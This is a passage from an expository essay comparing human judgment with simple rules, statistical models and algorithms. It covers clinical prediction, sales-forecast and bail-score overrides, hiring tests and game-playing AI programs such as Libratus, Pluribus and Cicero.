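| Residents, after learning about the formula | 13 of 15 (87%) | about 35 of 74 (47%) |
| Three-question rule | 15 of 15 (100%) | 35 of 74 (47%) |

The rule's lead amounts to two patients. Woike and colleagues also note that the rule was tested on the same 89 patients whose data were used to build it, which inflates any rule's score. Green and Mehr concluded only that the rule performed as well as the formula and the residents.

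Later accounts make stronger claims for the rule. Marewski and Gigerenzer write that it found more of the heart attacks, with fewer false alarms, than either the formula or the doctors, but the doctors in their comparison are those who sent 90 per cent of patients to the unit. Even Woike and colleagues write that the rule beat both the formula and the doctors in the 1997 study. *The power of simplicity*, an article on heuristics in sport and other kinds of performance, says the researchers "developed and implemented" the rule to replace the formula, but the 1997 study does not report that any doctor used it.

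If the rule had beaten both the doctors and the formula, as the bolder version claims, that would be a poor argument for leaving the decision to doctors. The original result is better evidence for human judgment, because the residents, working in their heads, did about as well as the formula. But they did so only after a statistical procedure had picked seven useful findings from 57 candidates and a colleague had told them the result.

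### Simple rules, complex models and people

As with 1/N and the Markowitz method, a simple rule's win over a complex model doesn't show that people judge better than the model. A proper test would compare a simple rule, a complex model and a person who sees the same facts but follows no written procedure.

Psychologists have compared human judgment with statistical methods since at least the 1940s. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly they were selected, in which experts and statistical methods predicted outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from psychosis. The statistical methods roughly matched or beat the experts in all but one study. Many of the methods were very simple. In a study by Theodore Sarbin, a formula using only school rank and an aptitude test predicted students' grades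 at least as well as counsellors who had also interviewed the students.

Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) tested whether a model of an expert's judgments could be more accurate than the expert. It used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had classified 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality test scores. Goldberg fitted a linear equation to each psychologist's judgments, without using the correct diagnoses. On average, the equations were slightly more accurate than the psychologists they modeled. Kahneman drew on demonstrations of this kind in his argument about inconsistency.

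In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes tested models whose weights do not come from a statistical fit to the outcomes, which is what "improper" means here. The simplest puts the clues on a common scale and gives each the same weight. Dawes compared this equal weighting with people, with models of those people in Goldberg's style, and with ordinary regression tested on new cases. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

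| Prediction | People | Models of those people | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression was the most accurate at telling psychosis from neurosis, and equal weights were the most accurate on the other two tasks. This gives some support to Gigerenzer's claim that a simple method can beat a more complex one. But people did worst on all three tasks. Dawes also tried random weights, making sure only that each clue counted in the right direction, and on average these beat the people too, with correlations of 0.30, 0.51 and 0.39.

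*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a later meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, found a smaller and less uniform gap. It combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Mechanical methods, meaning any fixed procedure from a simple count to a complex model, were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while people were clearly better in 6 to 16 per cent. In most of the rest, the two were about equally accurate. People did worse relative to mechanical methods when they had information from an interview, which counts against the idea that meeting the person gives human judgment an advantage.

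These studies mostly concern repeated tasks with a short list of possible outcomes, so they do not show how people would fare under radical uncertainty. Neither does Gigerenzer's example of an unstable world, because it involves no human forecaster. Gigerenzer reports that repeating last week's figure predicted flu-related doctor visits from 2007 to 2015 with an average error of 9 per cent, against 20 per cent for Google's model. In a later contest, a neural network beat this rule on forecasts three to four weeks ahead.

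### Who invents the rule, and who chooses it

A good reply to all this is that people invented these rules, and someone has to know which rule suits which situation. Dawes would have agreed with the first part. He thought people are good at picking out the clues that matter and knowing which way each one points, but bad at combining them.

The best example comes from business. A shop with thousands of customers wants to know which of them will buy again, so that it doesn't waste money on advertising to the rest. Managers in some companies used a rule based on experience and treated customers as inactive if they had bought nothing for nine months. Marketing researchers preferred the Pareto/NBD model. As Gigerenzer summarises it, the model assumes that customers buy at random moments and eventually drop out for good, with a different purchase rate and dropout rate for each customer.

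Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared the managers' rule with the model in *Instant Customer Base Analysis* (2008), using records from three companies. The rule classified 83 per cent of a clothing retailer's customers correctly, compared with 75 per cent for the model. For an airline, the figures were 77 and 74 per cent. For an online CD shop, where the managers' cut-off was six months, both methods scored 77 per cent.

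The managers deserve credit for using their experience to produce a rule at least as good as a sophisticated model, without needing a regression to work out what to look at. But they did not assess the customers one by one. The rule is a single line in a database query, and it would work just as well if every manager who helped invent it had left the company. A program could also search for such a rule by trying every cut-off from one month to two years on past records and keeping the most accurate.

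A computer could also build a rule like the hospital's without knowing any medicine. Woike and colleagues describe several recipes for building a tree of yes-or-no questions from data. In one, the builder calculates, for each finding, the share of patients with it who have the disease and the share of patients without it who are healthy. The first question is about the finding with the highest first share, the second is about the remaining finding with the highest second share, and later questions keep alternating between the two.

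They tested such trees on 11 medical datasets, building them with data from some patients and scoring them on others. The trees generally did better than a method that looks up earlier patients with the same findings. That method is easy to beat, since ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 combinations and most hospitals would have few patients, or none, for many of them. But according to *Translating predictive models into clinical practice*, trees made from routine hospital data also identify patients at risk of delirium after surgery about as well as more complex models do.

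So a person may not be needed to invent the rule, provided someone has recorded the right facts. The other half of the reply, that people know which rule to use, is harder to test. According to Marewski and Gigerenzer, memory limits people's choice of heuristics to those that use information they can recall, and learning leads them to favour strategies that have worked for them or others. Both depend on the past, so the earlier worry about intuition in new situations applies here too.

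Experiments partly support this worry. In *SSL* (2006), Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto asked volunteers to judge repeatedly which of two companies was more creditworthy, and told them after each choice whether they were right. The volunteers gradually moved towards whichever strategy worked better, take-the-best or weighing all the clues. People can therefore learn which strategy to use when feedback is quick and conditions are stable. In *Adaptive Flexibility and Maladaptive Routines in Selecting Fast and Frugal Decision Strategies* (2006), Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer had volunteers play a stock market game and changed which strategy worked best partway through. Many volunteers stuck with the one they had learned first. They were novices in a laboratory, and experienced professionals might adapt faster, but the stable-world principle depends on people judging well after conditions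 change, which is when many of these volunteers did badly.

AI systems can also use human strategies. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) gave ten ChatGPT models descriptions of 45 real patients and asked whether each patient needed emergency care, a non-emergency appointment or only self-care. In one version, they told the models to reason as experienced decision-makers often do, by checking whether the case resembles a familiar one, imagining carrying out the first promising action, and changing the plan if it seems likely to fail. In another, they told the models to form an idea of what was going on and revise it if the facts did not fit.

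With plain instructions, the models were right 63.3 per cent of the time. The first strategy raised this to 67.6 per cent and the second to 66.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from the 13 patients who needed only self-care. With plain instructions, the models had been as cautious as the Michigan doctors and gave these patients the right advice only 13.4 per cent of the time. The first strategy raised this to 29.8 per cent, but the models still wrongly sent such patients to a professional about 70 per cent of the time. The set included only two emergencies, so the experiment cannot show whether advising self-care more often is safe.

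Kopka and Feufel chose the strategies themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that an LLM can pick the right one unaided. They also didn't compare the models with people, and newer models may behave differently. But the experiment undermines the idea that strategies for uncertain situations are useful only when people apply them.

Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, go further and build heuristics into a software assistant. If a user asks it to put "a fruit" on the table, and the kitchen has apples, oranges and bananas, the assistant scores each fruit on how well it fits the request, whether it has come up recently and how well it matches the user's usual preferences. If the choice is still unclear, the assistant asks the user. In a simulated home, this design consistently outperformed assistants that relied on an LLM alone. Fu and Sridharan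 cite Gigerenzer's work as an inspiration, and their result supports his view that simple heuristics can improve on large models. But here too, people chose the heuristics in advance and a computer applied them.

That leaves people with the job of noticing when a rule does not fit a case. The Michigan pocket card carried a warning that diabetics can have ischemia with few or none of the signs on the chart. Seven patients in Green and Smith's records had heart attacks although the formula put their risk below 50 per cent, and two of them were diabetics whose attacks caused no pain. A doctor who knew that diabetics may lack the usual signs could send such a patient to the unit anyway, and Meehl accepted that a person should overrule a formula after learning a decisive fact that it leaves out. But once doctors know about an exception, they can add it to the rule as a fourth question.

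## When people override forecasts and risk scores

Overriding a formula makes sense when a person knows a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not contain. In Meehl's standard example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, with a probability of, say, 90 per cent, but the person using it learns that the man has just broken his leg. Exceptions like this, known as broken-leg cases, are too rare for anyone to write into a rule.

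The broken-leg argument is the strongest one for human discretion because it holds even if the person is inconsistent and predicts worse than the formula in every ordinary case. A statistician could add a variable for broken legs, but the records would contain too few of them to estimate its weight, and the next surprise might be a flood. Anyone who knows what a broken leg is can work out the consequence without records. Under radical uncertainty nobody can list all such facts in advance, so the argument gets stronger as the world becomes less stable.

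Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accepted all this in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), but warned that people free to overrule a formula see too many exceptions. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep a man at home. Most reasons for overruling a formula are much weaker. For example, a parole officer who thinks a prisoner is sincere may be wrong about that and about how much sincerity matters.

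### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no answers, and a person overrides n of them. Let q be the share of those overrides that are correct. Since there are only two possible answers, a correct override turns a wrong answer into a right one, and an incorrect override does the reverse. The number of right answers therefore changes by

nq − n(1 − q) = n(2q − 1)

This is positive only if q is more than a half. The person's accuracy on all the other cases does not matter.

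Here are two invented reviewers, each checking the same 1,000 cases, of which the formula gets 900 right.

| | Overrides | Share correct (q) | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0 | n/a | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Reviewer who overrides often | 100 | 0.32 | 32 | 68 | 864 |
| Reviewer who overrides rarely | 20 | 0.68 | about 14 | about 6 | about 907 |

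The busy reviewer loses 36 right answers, while the sparing one gains about 7. Yet the busy reviewer corrects 32 of the formula's mistakes, more than twice as many as the sparing one. Someone who remembers the successes better than the failures would be convinced that overriding works.

A q above a half is also harder to achieve than it looks. The formula is right 90 per cent of the time, so a reviewer who picked cases at random would have a q of only 0.1. To exceed a half, the reviewer has to find a group of cases in which the formula is wrong more often than right.

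The condition changes if some errors are worse than others. If sending home a patient with a heart attack is nine times as bad as wasting a bed, an override that admits a patient is worthwhile when 9q > 1 − q, or q > 0.1. A doctor could reasonably make many such overrides and be wrong about most of them. But the hospital could also admit more patients by lowering the formula's cut-off, which requires no knowledge of the individual patient. A fair test of overrides therefore has to separate people who know something about the case from people who merely prefer a different cut-off.

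### Company sales forecasts

Planners in large companies override forecasts every month. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies: a drug maker, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. In each company, software forecast a product's sales from its past sales, and staff then met to change the figure if they knew of something relevant, such as a coming promotion. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), reports that the food company changed 92 per cent of its forecasts and the other two manufacturers just over 60 per cent. The retailer, which had far more forecasts to make, changed 14 per cent in one product group and 8 per cent in another.

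The formula above does not quite fit sales forecasts, because a planner can adjust a forecast in the right direction but by too much. If the software predicts 600 units and the company sells 650, any new forecast between 600 and 700 is more accurate. Raising the forecast to 690 cuts the error from 50 to 40, while raising it to 720 increases the error to 70.

For the three manufacturers, the results depended heavily on the direction of the change. Errors here are percentages of actual sales.

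| | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,013 forecasts that planners raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| 3,392 forecasts that planners lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

Lowering a forecast usually made it much more accurate. Raising one slightly reduced the median error but greatly increased the average error, because some of the planners' increases were far too big. About 34 per cent of the increases should have been decreases, and another 32 per cent were in the right direction but too large. Fildes and colleagues blame optimism. The measure somewhat exaggerates the difference between raising and lowering, since a forecast can be 300 per cent too high but never more than 100 per cent too low.

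Larger adjustments were also more likely to be in the right direction. Among increases, 74 per cent of the larger ones were in the right direction, compared with 55 per cent of the smaller ones. For decreases, the figures were 79 and 63 per cent. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that making a big change takes courage, so planners do it only when they have reliable information about a coming event. Planners often made small changes to show they were doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, before people get tired. The large changes look like broken-leg cases, while many of the small ones look like the imaginary exceptions that Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned about.

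The manufacturers' changes cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that the gain would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned increases, but that figure is an average over only the lowered forecasts. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the planners changed, the ban would have cut the error by about 9 points, two and a half times the actual gain.

The retailer's planners were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which is deliberately higher than likely sales. Their increases therefore looked terrible as sales forecasts, doubling the average error from 32 to 65 per cent. Anyone scoring overrides has to know what the person was trying to predict.

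The software's forecasts were also poor. For those that the manufacturers left alone, the average error was 60.5 per cent, while simply repeating the last period's sales would have given 37.5 per cent. The software used only past sales, so its forecasts did not account for next month's promotion even when the company had fixed the date long before. A better system would include the promotion calendar, and planners would have fewer omissions to correct.

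### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

Overrides of sales forecasts are easier to check than overrides of risk scores in court. A company eventually learns how much of every product it sold, but a court learns whether a defendant would have come back for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. When a judge overrides a recommendation to release someone and the person goes to jail, nobody finds out whether the override was right.

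Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this problem partly by comparing strict and lenient judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Researchers can start with the people a lenient judge released, whose behaviour is known, and let an algorithm choose which of them to jail until as many people are jailed as under a strict judge. They then compare the crime rates under the algorithm and the strict judge. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime.

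These results suggest that the algorithm alone predicts better than judges alone, but they leave open whether judges could improve on the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges who already had an algorithm's advice. Its data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large city on the American east coast between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as age and past arrests, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

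The law in that city gives judges an unusually clear task. They should release most defendants and detain those likely to miss court or be arrested again, and they may consider nothing else. Angelova and colleagues compared the rate of such misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the rate there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share. A judge therefore gets neither credit nor blame for preferring to release more people.

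To estimate the algorithm's rate, the researchers had to fill in what the detained defendants would have done. In an invented example, judges who release 80 per cent of defendants with low risk scores see misconduct in 14 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see it in 15 per cent. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 16 per cent. The method assumes that the trend continues, although several ways of fitting it gave similar results. Some assumption of this kind is needed, because when the researchers allowed for every possibility, from all the detained defendants behaving well to all of them behaving badly, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

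In the main estimate, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. But the remaining 10 per cent of judges made more accurate decisions than the algorithm by overriding it.

These better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their success did not come from overriding it less. They seem to have used different information. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Like Gigerenzer's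 parent after the crocodile, they reacted to a recent event, but here the danger came from a different defendant.

Angelova and colleagues also ran a version of Goldberg's test by building a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The worse judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Goldberg would have expected, but the better judges outperformed theirs. This suggests that when the better judges departed from a regular pattern, they were drawing on knowledge and not just being inconsistent.

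A court that wanted to let only the better judges override would struggle to identify them. The 62 judges heard about 610 cases each on average, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to tell reliably who was good. The better judges were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that 62 is a small sample and calls the evidence about how the better judges used information suggestive.

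Other research supports the less favourable half of the result. Courthouse News reported that Ashesh Rambachan estimates at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. *Man and machine* describes laboratory experiments in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who did not, but clearly worse than the algorithm.

However, an algorithm's recommendation depends on a cut-off as well as a prediction, and the cut-off may be badly chosen. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a bail score, suggests that the score's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. A judge who releases more people than the score recommends could therefore be right without predicting better than the score.

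People who follow an algorithm don't always agree with it. Albright studied Kentucky, where only some bail decisions came with an algorithmic recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed what judges did even when the predictions stayed the same. One explanation is that judges get less of the blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. A low override rate may therefore reflect fear of blame as much as trust in the prediction.

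### Hiring against the test

Employers have the same problem as courts, since they never see how the people they turned down would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2018, Hoffman, Kahn and Li avoid having to guess by comparing managers who often hire against a test's advice with managers who seldom do.

"Discretion in Hiring" studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or answering calls. The firms began using an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Turnover was the firms' main worry, since the median worker left after 99 days and spent several weeks of that time in paid training. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25 per cent longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

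Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for each better-rated applicant who went without a job when a manager hired someone rated lower. Suppose three applicants rated green and two rated yellow, a lower rating, apply for two posts, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The manager has hired the yellow ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. The maximum is six, which would result from hiring both yellows ahead of all three greens, so the manager's exception rate is 2/6, or 33 per cent. Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, the average rate was 22 per cent.

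Managers who made more exceptions to the test hired workers who left sooner, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test missed, those workers should have stayed longer. Where the firms recorded output per hour, the researchers also found no sign that more exceptions meant more productive workers, so the managers don't appear to have been trading longer tenure for skill.

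The result is stronger evidence about managers than about individual exceptions. A manager who makes many exceptions might make some excellent ones and many poor ones. The data also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green applicant had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The study tried to allow for this by comparing managers in similar conditions, but it could not observe such refusals directly. The evidence is stronger for limiting the number of exceptions managers may make than for banning them.

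### Does the expert know something?

An expert can know something important and still be less accurate than a formula. For example, a doctor may notice a decisive fact about one patient but lose that advantage by judging the next ten inconsistently. A comparison of their overall accuracy would not show that the doctor had noticed something useful.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test for whether experts use information that an algorithm's inputs lack. They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The standard aid for deciding whom to admit is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for facts such as blood pressure, pulse and fainting. Like the doctors in Michigan, these doctors were cautious, admitting 86 per cent of patients although only about 42 per cent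 went on to need urgent treatment, come back to hospital within 30 days or die.

The score predicted better than the doctors, whose decisions were right for 55 per cent of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60 per cent. It would also have caught 98 per cent of the patients who had one of those bad outcomes, while the doctors caught 99 per cent.

But the score leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The patient's electronic record may not mention them either, but a doctor can ask. Suppose two patients match on all nine facts in the score, but only one takes blood thinners. The doctor admits that patient and sends the other home. If the first patient then needs urgent treatment and the second recovers, both decisions were right, and swapping them would have made both wrong.

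The test makes many such swaps. If doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine facts, their decisions about two identical patients are interchangeable, and a swap is as likely to help as to harm. In symbols, with X for the nine facts, D for the doctor's decision and Y for the outcome,

P(Y | X, D) = P(Y | X)

Alur and colleagues tested whether a doctor's decision helps predict a bad outcome once nine facts about the patient are known. They found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on those facts and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. The swap increased the number of errors in 42 pairs, reduced it in 2, and made no difference in the rest, where both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the doctors had known nothing beyond those facts, this result would have been as unlikely as getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses.

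One weakness is that admission can affect the outcome, since only a patient in hospital can have urgent treatment there. The design reduces this problem because a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, and patients who were sent home and came back also counted. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle cases where the decision affects the outcome.

Even a strong result shows only that doctors have useful information, not that they should be free to overrule the score. To meet the override condition, they must also use that information well enough to be right more than half the time. As with diabetes in the Michigan rule, a hospital could add a question about blood thinners to the score and ask the doctor whether the patient takes them, instead of asking for an overall judgment. That works only for exceptions that someone has thought of, so a doctor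 would still have to notice the others.

### When the system can read the file

A formula that uses nine facts can't account for another one, such as a broken leg, but an LLM can if the description of the case mentions it.

In the bail study, most of what the better judges knew was probably in writing. Judges in that city generally decided before the hearing, using a report that included the algorithm's score. The report also described the charges and sometimes noted that the defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness. The algorithm did not use these details, but an LLM could. The better judges outperformed a points system, but they may not outperform a system that reads the whole report. The study did not test such a system.

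An LLM reading a case file cannot use facts that nobody has written down. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two reasons for letting judges override an algorithm: the data may contain errors, or the case may have unusual features that make the algorithm unreliable. An LLM might recognise an unusual feature in the file, but a false statement consistent with the rest of the file would mislead it as it would a formula. A person at the bedside can see a plaster cast that the file doesn't mention. This advantage comes from access to the patient, though, and it shrinks if the LLM can question the patient or examine a photograph.

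Text also makes human knowledge harder to measure. The swapping test needs pairs of cases that look the same to the algorithm. Two patients can easily share nine facts, but they almost never have identical medical notes. Alur and colleagues warn that their procedure does not extend naturally to data with many features, and they suggest other statistical methods for such data. If an LLM read the notes, it would be harder to tell whether a doctor who disagreed with it knew something the notes left out or had only read them differently.

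People may also correct for things that the system already accounts for. Suppose a promotion will add 50 sales to the usual 600. If the forecasting software ignores promotions, a planner is right to add 50 to its forecast. But if new software's inputs include the marketing plan and it already predicts 650, a planner who still adds 50 out of habit will forecast 700. To avoid this, planners must know what the forecast already includes, which is easy to state for a formula with a few inputs and much harder for an LLM.

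Finally, the same reviewer will find it harder to improve on a better system. If a system is wrong in a share e of cases, a reviewer improves on it only by being more than (1 − e)/e times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. That threshold is 9 times if 10 per cent of the system's answers are wrong, and 49 times if 2 per cent are. The sparing reviewer in the earlier example, where the error rate was 10 per cent, was about 19 times as likely and gained about 7 right answers. If that reviewer spotted errors and raised false alarms at the same rates with the better system, 1,000 cases would bring about 3 corrections and 7 new mistakes, a loss of about 4 right answers. To avoid this loss, the reviewer would need to override less often, or the system's remaining errors would have to be easier for a person to see.

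## Poker, Diplomacy and Go

It is much easier to tell whether a person or a program is better at a game, because a game ends with a result, whereas courts and employers never learn how the people they turned away would have behaved. Chess and Go, which Gigerenzer counts as stable, also let both players see the whole position. But poker players hide their cards and bluff. In Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War, seven players negotiate in private and may break any promise they make. GeekWire, reporting on a poker match in 2017, wrote that bluffing had seemed distinctively human and that people once expected such games to be hard for machine learning.

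Poker is hard for computers mainly because they can't simply look for the best move, as they can in chess, and only partly because they can't read faces. The value of a move in poker depends on how often the player makes it, as Brown and Sandholm (2018) explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. Opponents soon learn to fold against someone who bets heavily only with strong cards, and to call someone who bluffs all the time.

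Here is an invented example. The pot holds 100 dollars, and on the last round a player bets another 100, either with a hand sure to win or as a bluff sure to lose. The opponent must pay 100 for a chance to win 200. If a share b of such bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

200b − 100(1 − b)

This is zero when b is one third. The opponent can profit by always folding if the player bluffs less often than that, and by always calling if the player bluffs more often. At exactly one third, neither choice gives the opponent an advantage. So bluffing well depends partly on choosing the right frequencies, which a computer can calculate.

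### Regret matching

Most strong poker programs find these frequencies with a method based on regret matching. After each round, the player works out how much better each alternative would have done and adds the difference to a running total, the "regret" for that move. The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to its regret:

probability of a move = its regret / sum of all positive regrets

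Moves with negative regret get a probability of zero. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a survey, illustrates the method with rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. In the first round, the player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, scoring 1 more, and scissors would have won, scoring 2 more. The regrets are therefore 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. They add up to 3, so the player next chooses rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

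| Round | Player | Opponent | Total regrets (rock, paper, scissors) | Next mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Rock | Scissors | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In the second round, the player loses with scissors to rock, which adds 1 to the regret for rock and 2 to the regret for paper. In the third, the player wins with rock. Paper would have done 2 worse and scissors 1 worse, so their regret totals fall to 1 each.

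The mix will move away from equal thirds again in the next round. But Hart and Mas-Colell proved that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If two copies of the method play each other at a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing each move a third of the time. A player who does this cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, and doesn't need to predict the opponent.

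In rock-paper-scissors this player cannot win on average either. But poker opponents can make many kinds of costly mistakes, and a program that plays close to the equilibrium profits from these without having to detect them.

### Poker against professionals

To extend regret matching to poker, a program plays against itself and records regrets for every decision point. After each simulated hand, it calculates what the other moves at each decision would have earned, which it can do because it has both players' strategies.

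Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to go through. Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus therefore began with a smaller version of the game that treated similar bets and similar hands as identical. For example, it sorted the 55 million possible hands on the third betting round into 2.5 million groups. It used this smaller game to compute a rough strategy for the whole game. During play, it searched for a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand that still fitted the rough one. It also used its opponents' bets to decide which gaps in the rough strategy to fill.

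In January 2017, Libratus, a poker program built by Brown and Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days, with $200,000 in prize money to keep the professionals trying. The university reports that Libratus beat each of them and won an average of 14.7 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands. A strong professional typically wins about 5.

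With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing. Brown and Sandholm nevertheless used similar methods to build Pluribus, a program for six-player poker described in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). Its basic strategy took eight days to compute and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, all of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In a second experiment, professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

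These margins are less certain than the one for Libratus. But Pluribus never adapted to its opponents, so the professionals had 12 days to study a fixed strategy. Pluribus's steady results suggest they found no weakness they could exploit.

### Stratego and other games of hidden information

In Texas hold'em, an opponent can hold only 1,326 pairs of cards. In Stratego, a board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, which makes methods like those of Libratus impractical. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that learned from self-play without any search and reached expert level. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it ranked third among expert players on the Gravon games site.

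The best human players stayed ahead until 2025. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) then introduced Ataraxos, a program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It guesses many possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, plays out its candidate moves against each one, and shifts towards the moves that do best. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, and he had time between games to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played it 40 times and won twice.

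People don't seem to have an advantage over AI in fast games with a changing map either. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game in which players move at the same time and see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

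### Cicero and the value of talk

Diplomacy looks like a better test of human intuition, because players have to persuade each other in ordinary language. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero, which combined a language model with a system for planning moves, scored more than twice the human average in an online league. It finished in the top 10 per cent of players who played more than one game.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of this success came from negotiation. In the first experiment, Cicero played itself 180 times, with some copies able to send messages and others silent. A copy gained 2.8 more supply centres, the territories that decide the game, by playing France instead of Russia, a middling country. The best form of communication added only 0.2 centres, and the true effect could have been zero.

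That comparison shows how little Cicero gains from talking to other copies of itself, which might be harder or easier to persuade than people. So Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally good. For all seven countries, Cicero also ended with more supply centres on average than people playing the same country.

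Cicero won mainly through tactics, and in 2024 people were still better at persuasion. When a person suggested a move to another person, the recipient dropped an earlier plan and made that move 21.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent when Cicero made the suggestion. People also suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people, although Cicero seems to have broken its promises less often. The human players knew that a program was playing and often worked out which players it controlled, which may have made them less willing to cooperate.

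### General language models at the table

All these programs were built for particular games. LLMs can play poker from only a description of the hand, but they play much worse than specialised programs. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had each of 14 models play 5,000 hands of two-player poker against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman program. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, later tested whether rules written by human experts would help.

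| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI, in big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
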